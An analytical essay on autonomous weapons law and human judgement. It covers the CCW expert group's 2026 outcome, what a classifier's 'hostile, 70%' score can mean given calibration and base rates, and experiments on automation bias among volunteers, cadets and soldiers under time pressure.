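Delegates also discussed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. Canada did not regard the listed control measures as obligations that all apply together, but the ICRC insisted that every measure was required. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC also pointed out that the draft measures set no precise limits, for example on the area a weapon may cover or for how long.

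The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

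States disagree about what the references to control and judgement add. Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that weapons may still act to protect themselves within limits that a person authorised earlier. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The report therefore supports the principle that people must exercise judgement, but it does not specify how many seconds the ship's operator needs to do so.

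This view may not apply to the operator's shot. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. In den Bosch stressed that the test is capability, so the Phalanx gun might be covered if it can destroy a crewed aircraft, although the navy bought it to stop missiles. But the adopted text keeps the June draft's exception for specific targets that people have chosen. They may choose a particular formation, but naming a class such as "bombers" is not enough. A hurried approval of one track would arguably still count as choosing a specific target, though ARI's minimum would at least cover that case.

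In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the description a mixed success. On a literal reading, another ship's radar could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply target data to one.

By September, more than 70 states supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated the progress but was enough to start on a treaty.

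The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. According to Løvold's pro-treaty account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". During the last night, delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The resulting mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

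JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026).

Support for a treaty is ambiguous evidence of what the law now requires. A state may want a treaty because it thinks the law already requires human judgement and wants that requirement stated more clearly, or because it thinks the law doesn't require it yet. Løvold reports that delegates at the conference considered wording under which the instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

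### If the enemy does not wait

ARI itself raises the main military objection to its five-second minimum, which is that the wait would put American forces at a disadvantage if Chinese or Russian weapons engage at machine speed. ARI answers that American systems already work with delays, because data arrives late and because air defences such as Aegis give supervisors a few seconds to intervene. But adding another delay to these could still do harm.

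The objection is weak for a single aircraft, since the wait uses only 5% of the ship's time, but it is stronger against a mass attack. Suppose ten aircraft reach the 20 km line together and one operator gives each of them five seconds in turn. The ship fires at the tenth after 50 seconds, when that aircraft is only 7.5 km away. If the ten waits run at the same time, the ship can fire at all of them after five seconds, but the operator has had only half a second for each. A useful minimum would therefore have to limit how many contacts one person handles. The navy could meet that limit with more operators, but it would need a larger crew and more consoles.

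The objection also doesn't change existing duties. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, violations by one side do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians. A faster enemy may be a good reason not to adopt a fixed five-second rule, but it doesn't make it lawful to fire at an aircraft that the operator has no reasonable ground to think is hostile.

Better sensors can also give the operator more time without delaying the shot. Davit Khachatryan makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) for unmanned aircraft that fly ahead of a crewed fighter. The US Air Force and the company Anduril are developing one called Fury. Such an aircraft could draw enemy fire and extend the range of the pilot's sensors. A pilot who isn't dodging missiles can compare the sensor readings, check for civilians and, if necessary, break off.

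An escort flying 10 km ahead could give the pilot in the example much more time to identify the unknown aircraft. When the escort reaches it, the fighter is still about 18 seconds away at a closing speed of 550 metres a second. If the escort can send back a clear picture of the markings, the pilot has those 18 seconds to study it, compared with less than four seconds for the last 2 km of a head-on approach. At night or in cloud, the picture may be no better than the pilot's own view.

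Khachatryan argues that this extra time would also make the law stricter in practice. An uncertainty that excuses a pilot today may not excuse one whose escort has sent a usable picture. By the same reasoning, a commander who leaves an available escort on the ground for no good reason will find it harder to argue that a closer look was not feasible, though this does not affect a force that owns no such aircraft.

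The argument depends on escorts working in combat, and Khachatryan offers no trial results showing that they do. An enemy can jam or deceive their sensors. Supervising several escorts takes attention, and a pilot may trust a label because the escort's earlier labels were right. Khachatryan therefore wants realistic trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, in which pilots show that they can recognise a doubtful identification and abort while supervising the escort. Commanders would also have to reserve the extra seconds for checking rather than use them to give the same pilot a second target.

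## What a probability figure can and cannot support

The warship's "hostile, 70%" label meets Norway's "more likely than not" test only if more than half of the aircraft given that label in the conditions the ship is facing are actually hostile. The way the software produces the number does not guarantee this.

### Where the 70% comes from

A classifier usually first gives each possible label a raw score, which can be any number. Suppose it gives "hostile" 2.0 and "civil" 1.15. A standard formula called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 3.16. It then divides each result by their total, which gives 0.70 and 0.30. These figures add up to 1, as probabilities do, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that the formula does not guarantee that they match how often the classifier is right.

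A classifier is *calibrated* when its scores match how often it is correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of detections that score 0.8 and are correct about 80% of the time. To check the warship's display, the navy could collect 1,000 past contacts that scored about 70% and count how many were hostile. If 700 were, the display is calibrated at that score, but if 450 were, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Engineers often average such gaps across all scores, weighted by how often each score occurs, and call the result the expected calibration error.

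The operator needs scores that are calibrated and that also separate bombers from airliners. If one aircraft in 200 is hostile, a display that showed "hostile, 0.5%" for every contact would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator tell which contacts are hostile.

### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

A classifier can lose its calibration when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud at five levels of severity. On clear pictures, the models were right 84% of the time on average, with a calibration error of about four percentage points. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. The models' confidence fell much less, so by the third level the calibration error exceeded 20 points for all but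 one model, and almost all were overconfident.

The models' calibration rankings also changed. The correlation between their rankings on clear pictures and at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A navy that chose the best-calibrated model in clear weather would have learned almost nothing about which model to trust in cloud.

The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which engineers choose using examples with known answers. Dividing by 2 would turn the warship's 70% into 60%. Lehmann and colleagues chose the constant using clear pictures, and it could not correct for the cloud. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. Such repairs can leave a model worse calibrated under severe changes than no repair would, according to *Beyond Overconfidence*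 (2025).

This is a problem for Sari's suggestion that a machine applies the rule of doubt if it holds fire below a suitable level of confidence. Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether models could avoid mistakes by declining to answer when their confidence was low. In the heaviest cloud, the models almost never declined to answer, although about 85% of their answers were wrong. The pictures showed landscapes and the clouds were artificial, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a naval radar errs. But they are good evidence that a confidence threshold can fail in the conditions where the operator most needs it.

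Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, trained software to sort aircraft into eight types using one second of movement and radar reflection data at a time. They found no public training data, so they simulated 500 tracks of each type. The software got the type right 88% of the time.

However, they set a speed range of 75 to 105 metres a second for both bombers and airliners, and the warship's contact is flying at 250. Of the eight types, only missiles, fighters and (at the top of their range) military helicopters reach that speed. Those tracks include no airliner at cruising speed, so software trained on them might well classify one as a fighter.

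The 88% also includes some answers that would not help the operator. Bombers and airliners looked so alike in the data that Bhutia and colleagues let the software answer "bomber or airliner", and they counted an answer as correct if it included the true type. Such an answer is better than a false identification, but it does not establish whether the aircraft is a lawful target.

The "hostile" label depends on the type of aircraft and on whether it is attacking, which mainly means pointing towards the observer and getting closer. An airliner whose route passes over the ship does both. The software's 93% accuracy on intent measures how often it agrees with labels that follow these rules, so it doesn't show how often the software correctly identifies what a crew intends to do.

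An accuracy rate only indicates how a system performs in a test environment, according to the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026). In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) imagine an army that buys a drone-detecting radar because it is 85% accurate. The manufacturer trained it only on data from clear, dry weather and keeps its research design secret. In a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, the commander trusts it and responds at the wrong moment, and the army loses its base. Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register their research design in advance, so that buyers can see which conditions the accuracy figure covers.

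### How common hostile aircraft are

Even if a classifier works as well at sea as it did in tests, the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile also depends on what share of all tracks are hostile, so the operator cannot judge that chance from the flag alone. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of civil ones. If one track in 200 is hostile, 20,000 tracks include 100 hostile aircraft and 19,900 civil ones. The classifier flags 95 of the hostile aircraft and 995 of the civil ones, so a flagged aircraft has about a 9% chance of being hostile (95 ÷ 1,090). If half the tracks are hostile, it flags 9,500 hostile aircraft and 500 civil ones, and the chance is 95%.

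The share of tracks that are hostile is the *base rate*. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a flag from this classifier multiplies the odds of hostility by 19 (95% ÷ 5%), whatever the odds were before:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 9 | 70% |
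| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Rates as low as the one in the first row occur in war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air defence system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. If the classifier in the example had examined each missile and each sortie once, it would have flagged eight or nine missiles and about 2,050 friendly sorties. Even with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it would have flagged 41 friendly sorties. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even very rare failures could lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft.

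The base rate also affects what the score on the warship's display means. A classifier's probabilities have to change when the share of each class changes, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets out. Suppose engineers trained the warship's software on equal numbers of hostile and civil aircraft, as Bhutia and colleagues used equal numbers of each type. A score of 70% then means the evidence favours "hostile" by 7 to 3. Where only one track in 200 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 597, or about a 1.2% chance that the track is hostile. Unless someone has corrected the score for local traffic, the display will still read 70%.

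The operator therefore has to know which situation applies, and cannot learn this from the score. Before the watch, the captain can estimate the base rate, meaning the share of tracks that are hostile, from flight schedules, recent traffic and intelligence about enemy bases. The estimate depends on which aircraft the captain counts. One in 200 of all tracks might be hostile, but one in five of those that leave an air route at night and turn towards the ship. The narrower group is more relevant, though its rate is harder to estimate because it contains fewer past cases. The enemy also decides when to attack, so last week's rate may be badly wrong today.

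Independent evidence can overcome a low base rate. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flagged the aircraft, the chance would rise from 9% to 64%, and a third flag would raise it to 97%. If all three sensors react to the same thing, such as the aircraft's speed, the extra flags add little.

### A known 70% and a vague one

Suppose the operator knows the classifier's error rates exactly, but knows only that the base rate is between one in 30 and one in three. A flag then means a chance of hostility between 40% and 90%.

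Bhutia and colleagues' software can represent this kind of ignorance. It uses *belief functions*, which can give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. It might put 0.4 on "bomber", 0.1 on "airliner" and 0.5 on "bomber or airliner". The probability of a bomber is then between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on how much of the shared 0.5 is assigned to "bomber". A common way to get a single figure is to split the 0.5 equally, which gives 65%. A display that showed only the 65% would hide that half the weight does not distinguish a bomber from an airliner. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, lists recognising unreliable predictions among the field's future tasks.

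Decision theorists disagree about how to act on a range of probabilities. Some hold that a rational person should weigh the probabilities in the range and settle on one figure. An operator who settles on 65% should then make the same choice as one who knows from thousands of cases that the chance is 65%. On this view, the difference between the two operators' evidence matters mainly when there is time to learn more, because new evidence can move the first operator's figure much further than the second's.

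Others keep the whole range and compare the options across it. Suppose again that a bomber would kill 200 sailors and an airliner carries 200 people, and that the ship's missile never misses. The expected number of deaths is:

| | If the chance of hostility is 40% | If it is 90% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| Hold fire, with no other defences | 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Hold fire, with defences that stop half of attacks | 40 | 90 | 90 |

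Whether or not the ship has other defences, firing is better at 90% and holding fire is better at 40%. A permissive rule allows any option that is best somewhere in the range, so it allows both. Under a cautious rule, the operator chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The operator would fire if the ship has no other defences and hold fire if it has defences that stop half of attacks, so this rule does not always protect the passengers.

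Where the permissive rule allows both options, the rule of doubt gives the operator a legal reason to hold fire. It is less clear how to apply a test such as "more likely than not" to a range. The midpoint of 65% passes, but the lower end of 40% does not. The lower end seems the better choice, because an operator who cannot rule out 40% cannot justifiably say that the aircraft is probably hostile. However, an anxious analyst could then widen the range until no shot would pass, so the range should include only figures that the evidence makes reasonably plausible.

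### What a 20-second look is worth

If the operator knows the figure is 70% and has time, they can also check again. Suppose a 20-second look raises the figure to 95% about 71% of the time and lowers it to 10% otherwise. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is still 70%, because an operator who expected the look to raise the figure on average should have raised it already.

With the same 200 sailors and 200 passengers, a missile that never misses and no other defences, the look changes the outcome like this:

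| | Fire at once | Look first, and fire only at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying an airliner | 30% | 3.5% |
| Chance that a bomber gets through | 0% | 2.9% |
| Expected deaths | 60 | 13 |

Looking before firing saves 47 lives on average. An operator who starts looking before the aircraft is within 25 km can still fire by the time it is 20 km away. If the delay made the missile less reliable, looking first would still be better unless the chance of stopping a bomber fell by more than 35 percentage points.

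A look has no value in this calculation if no result could change the decision. If the only possible results were 60% and 75%, an operator who compared only expected deaths would fire either way.

The law leads to much the same answer. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that a precaution is feasible, and therefore required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. The look reduces expected passenger deaths from 60 to 7 and adds about 6 expected deaths among the crew. The duty to do everything feasible to verify the target therefore requires the look while there is time for it. It would often require the look even if the display read 95%, because a 5% chance of killing 200 passengers still means 10 expected deaths, and a check that does not disadvantage the ship needs little benefit to justify it.

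Wolf also applies the duty to earlier stages, including choosing the features that software uses to recognise targets. There, Wolf's first possible precaution is to establish how often the software wrongly identifies something as a target. If a navy could have measured how often "hostile, 70%" is wrong but never did, it may therefore have failed to take a feasible precaution before the aircraft appeared.

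### When there is no time to look

At 20 km there is no time for the look, so the figure stays at 70%. The operator may not assume that the look would have raised the figure to 95%, since about three times in ten it would have lowered the figure to 10%.

Voss argues that decision-makers who cannot get more intelligence must still work out what is reasonable on the intelligence they have. For the operator, that includes what the crew knows about how the software produced its score. If the 70% figure is sound, whether the shot is lawful depends on which legal test applies. But if the software learned from equal numbers of hostile and civil aircraft and the ship is beside a busy air route, the real chance that the aircraft is hostile may be close to 1%, in which case even Norway's test would forbid the shot.

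Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party cannot excuse missing precautions by deliberately shortening the time for them. A navy that set its display to show contacts only when they reached 21 km would therefore still be accountable for failing to check them.

### Statistics about a group and a shot at one aircraft

Even a high, well-founded figure may not be enough. Suppose reliable intelligence shows that 95% of the aircraft crossing an area today are bombers, and the operator knows nothing about a particular aircraft except that it is crossing the area. The 95% figure is sound, but it describes only the aircraft as a group.

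Courts hesitate to find against a person on statistical evidence alone. In a well-known hypothetical, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 50 of them bought tickets. Each spectator is 95% likely to have sneaked in, yet most lawyers think a court should not make a spectator pay on that figure alone, even though a civil claim normally need only be more likely than not. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the highest court of Massachusetts rejected a claim by a driver whom a bus had forced into a parked car. The main evidence against the bus company was that no other company had a licence to run buses on that street. The judges accepted that the mathematical chances might somewhat favour the driver's claim, but held that this was not enough.

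One explanation is that such evidence would be the same whether or not the accusation was true. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, and Devitt (2021) applies this idea to soldiers in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In Devitt's example, an enemy sends a tank crew a fake data feed that shows civilians in front of a building, and by chance there really are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, but they would have believed the same if the street had been empty. The rodeo's ticket sales have the same weakness, because they would be no different if this spectator had paid. By contrast, a witness probably would not have reported seeing the spectator climb the fence if the spectator had paid.

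Another explanation is that relying on ticket sales alone would be unfair, because the court could then hold all 1,000 spectators liable, including the 50 who paid and had no way to avoid it.

The aircraft's presence in the area is consistent with it being either an airliner or a bomber. If it were an airliner, the 95% figure would be the same and the operator would still fire, however carefully the crew kept to their route. By contrast, signals from a bomber's targeting radar would be evidence about this particular aircraft.

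But firing differs from giving a verdict, because a court that lacks proof can dismiss the claim, whereas an operator who holds fire may let a bomber through. Attacking enemy aircrew also doesn't imply that they are guilty of anything, so the unfairness of blaming someone on the basis of statistics is not the issue. Wolf adds that identification is only ever probable. Even a uniform is only a sign that the wearer usually belongs to the enemy's forces. If an operator fires 100 times on evidence that is right 95% of the time, about five shots will hit the wrong aircraft, whether the evidence is radar signals or the traffic in the area.

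If only the number of deaths matters, the courts' hesitation therefore has no place in targeting. But the law still gives a reason to carry part of it over, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack. The figure for the area applies equally to every aircraft there, so an operator who has time to check this one must do so. An operator with no time at all is in a harder position, but will rarely have only that figure, because the display also shows the aircraft's course, height and codes.

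Even evidence about the particular aircraft is not always enough to justify firing. A classifier's flag is such evidence, since an airliner has a 95% chance of not being flagged. But where only one track in 200 is hostile, a flagged aircraft still has only a 9% chance of being hostile. Human Rights Watch objects to replacing the qualitative judgements that IHL demands with statistical inference. That is a good objection to firing because of the traffic in the area alone, but an operator who ignored statistics altogether could mistake that 9% chance for 95%.

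## How people decide in seconds: the experiments

An operator who understands what "hostile, 70%" can mean may still approve the shot just because the display labels the target hostile. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. Human approval protects an airliner only if the person can at least sometimes tell when the software is wrong.

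### Early experiments

Engineers were already worrying about automation bias in fast targeting in 2004, when M. L. Cummings wrote a conference paper on it. Cummings later worked with Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants matched missiles to missions with the help of software, and the researchers changed the time limits towards the end of the task. They expected people under pressure to rely more on the software.

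Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

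Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched to follow an AI more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect practice scores did so 18% of the time. This is partly sensible, since people who can't do the task have good reason to take advice. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds, but Horowitz and Kahn made those rounds harder by both hiding parts of the aircraft and limiting the time, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

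Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 online volunteers. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random answer, and they could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

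When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online volunteers 67%. The students' initial identifications were right in 72% of trials, but their final ones were right in only 54% of the trials where the robot disagreed. For the volunteers, the figures were 65% and 41%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues had shown them pictures of children whom an error might kill.

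However, participants had as long as they liked to decide, so the experiment tests how people judge after a brief look at the evidence, not how they judge under time pressure. They couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's answer. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. An operator whose display shows only the label "hostile" similarly has little to check it against.

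### Soldiers and cadets

Results from military samples are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the public.

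Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate algorithm aversion, because it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, of which about 258 would have had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count the cadet as having rejected it in 229 trials. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the timed rounds, they made only about 60 errors that the AI could have corrected, and they accepted the correction in about half of those cases. By the same estimate, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about 10% of the time.

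That is roughly what the navy would want, an operator who takes good advice much more often than bad. The estimate would be less impressive if the cadets did worse under pressure than in practice. It also comes only from the easier rounds, in which the cadets could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Australian cadets seem to have ignored AI-style labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone. The cadets' orders allowed them to shoot only on positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI, and some of these labels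 were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to whether the cadets shot. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as Holbrook and colleagues found.

The cadets could see what the stranger was holding, which may explain why the labels didn't matter. Holbrook's participants may have deferred so often because they had nothing left to look at. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

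For a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, and that the gap was widest where a strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

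Shereshevsky concludes that lawyers have been too quick to assume that people will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, though he rightly warns against relying on a single study. Approving fewer strikes on a machine's advice is a sign of caution, but it doesn't show that soldiers can tell which strikes the machine has got wrong. The reported comparison is also between sources of advice, not between long and short deadlines.

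### What happens when the time shrinks

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) is the cleanest test of time pressure. In the experiment, 129 online volunteers saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

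| Time to look | Answers changed | Final accuracy | Drop in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31% |

People relied on the system more when they had less time, but the effect was small. The difference between 2 and 10 seconds was about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.23), and an earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces found no significant effect. The last column suggests that hurried people also accept more of the system's errors, but that difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, which is too few for a good test.

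Confidence had more effect than time on whether participants switched to the system's answer. When they had guessed at first, they switched in 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they felt certain, they switched in 6.7% of trials whether the system was right or wrong. They seem to have relied on their own confidence, with little sense of when the system was wrong.

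Hua's participants were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with the system. The system alone would have scored 92%. On those figures, the human check lowered accuracy, because people overruled correct answers more often than they caught errors. But the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy in advance. At sea, nobody can be sure that the software is still as accurate as it was in tests, and Holbrook's random robot shows what happens if people keep deferring to a machine that is no longer useful.

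*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading pathology images, found an effect of time pressure similar to the one for faces. Participants moved about 48% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without time pressure, and 54% with it. The comparison had only 28 participants.

It matters whether people get time before or after seeing an AI's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which reviews research for ambulance crews, reports that people rely more on an AI if they have had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice, and are less likely to follow it blindly if they have enough time afterwards. But in an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. The findings are compatible if extra time lets people reconsider whichever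 answer they started from. Extra time would then help most when that answer was wrong, and a fixed delay, such as the five seconds proposed in Washington, would do more good if the operator had something to examine during it.

### Why judgement fails under pressure

*From 911 to Hospital* describes stress as narrowing attention. People take in less of the situation and think about it less flexibly. On the warship, an operator watching the range fall from 30 km to 25 km may not notice that the contact is climbing. An airliner that has just taken off is more likely to climb than an attacking bomber is.

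Inflexible thinking also leads people to fit new facts to what they already expect. An operator who expects an attack may take the contact's silence as confirmation, and then a turn towards the ship as further confirmation, although an aircraft following a bend in an air route would make the same turn. Labelling the contact "hostile" at the start makes this worse, because the operator then interprets everything else to fit the label.

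Deference is a separate mechanism. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whom Horowitz and Kahn quote, describe automation as a "heuristic replacement" for seeking information oneself. An operator who follows bad advice makes an *error of commission*, and one who fails to act because the machine raised no alarm makes an *error of omission*. Errors of omission are the greater danger for an operator on the loop, whose weapon fires unless someone intervenes. The West Point experiment could measure only errors of commission.

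People also defer to other people. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as for an AI (6.5%). An operator might defer to a confident colleague as readily as to a machine.

Reliable automation can make people less careful. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the warship's display has been right on the last 500 contacts, the operator has had no practice at spotting its errors. In most of these experiments the automation was often wrong, so they may understate the problem at sea.

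Long periods of passive watching cause further problems. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people looking for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. As they tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which is dangerous when the operator controls a weapon. Dobos and colleagues also discuss the fear that soldiers who hand over decisions for years will lose the ability to make them. That is plausible, but their experiment consisted of 12 short clips and could not test it.

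People may not notice these effects on themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethics, nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. These answers are better evidence of what people think of machines than of what they would do with ten seconds left to decide.

### Training and displays

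The gap between cadets (8%) and the public (18%) is the best available figure for what military education might achieve. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public in more than training. They also took part three years later, after AI had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in AI may help, but in their own analysis a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

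A short course could even backfire. In the nine-country survey, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake, but the results are a reason to test whether operators can catch errors as well as whether they understand the system.

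Cadets responded to information about reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that a trained operator on the warship would make some use of the display's record of errors if the navy provided it.

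Hua's participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, but they could not tell from that overall figure which answers were wrong. To do that, they needed information about the individual case. A display could help by showing the reasons for a "hostile" classification and what information the software lacked.

In *Black Box Warfare*, soldiers were less willing to approve strikes recommended by an AI than by a human officer, but giving them more detail eliminated the difference. The abstract describes this result as more thoughtful evaluation, but the clearest effect is the greater willingness to approve the AI's strikes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the strikes were. Kahn and colleagues note other research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

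*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. An article in War on the Rocks adds that software can take away a commander's choice by showing only one "best" target and filtering out the alternatives. It proposes requiring systems to show competing explanations and uncertainty, even if that is slower. On the warship, that could mean showing "airliner, 30%" beside "hostile, 70%", with the evidence for each.

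Another option is to make operators commit to a view before they see the software's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures like this reduced overtrust. Such measures don't eliminate it, since participants in Holbrook's own study also answered first and then deferred to the AI. Answering first also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes research in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice at the start. With 100 seconds, the navy could hide the label for the first ten while the operator studied the track, but it could not do this with only five.

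### How far volunteers can stand for crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public was a reasonable substitute for military operators, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to think they would do it differently from the public. The West Point results have weakened that argument. The cadets were much better at the task than the public, getting 77% right in practice against 52%, and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

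Experience does not guarantee skill, however. Hua and colleagues point out that people who match faces for a living often do no better than beginners, although trained specialists do. Cadets are still students, and none of these experiments tested a trained air defence crew working to a short deadline with an unreliable display, where only one contact in hundreds was hostile. Experiments also cannot make participants believe that they are about to die.

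The results from volunteers are therefore better evidence of how people can go wrong than of how often a crew would. It would be unwise to plan on either a 67% reversal rate or the cadets' 8% at sea.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

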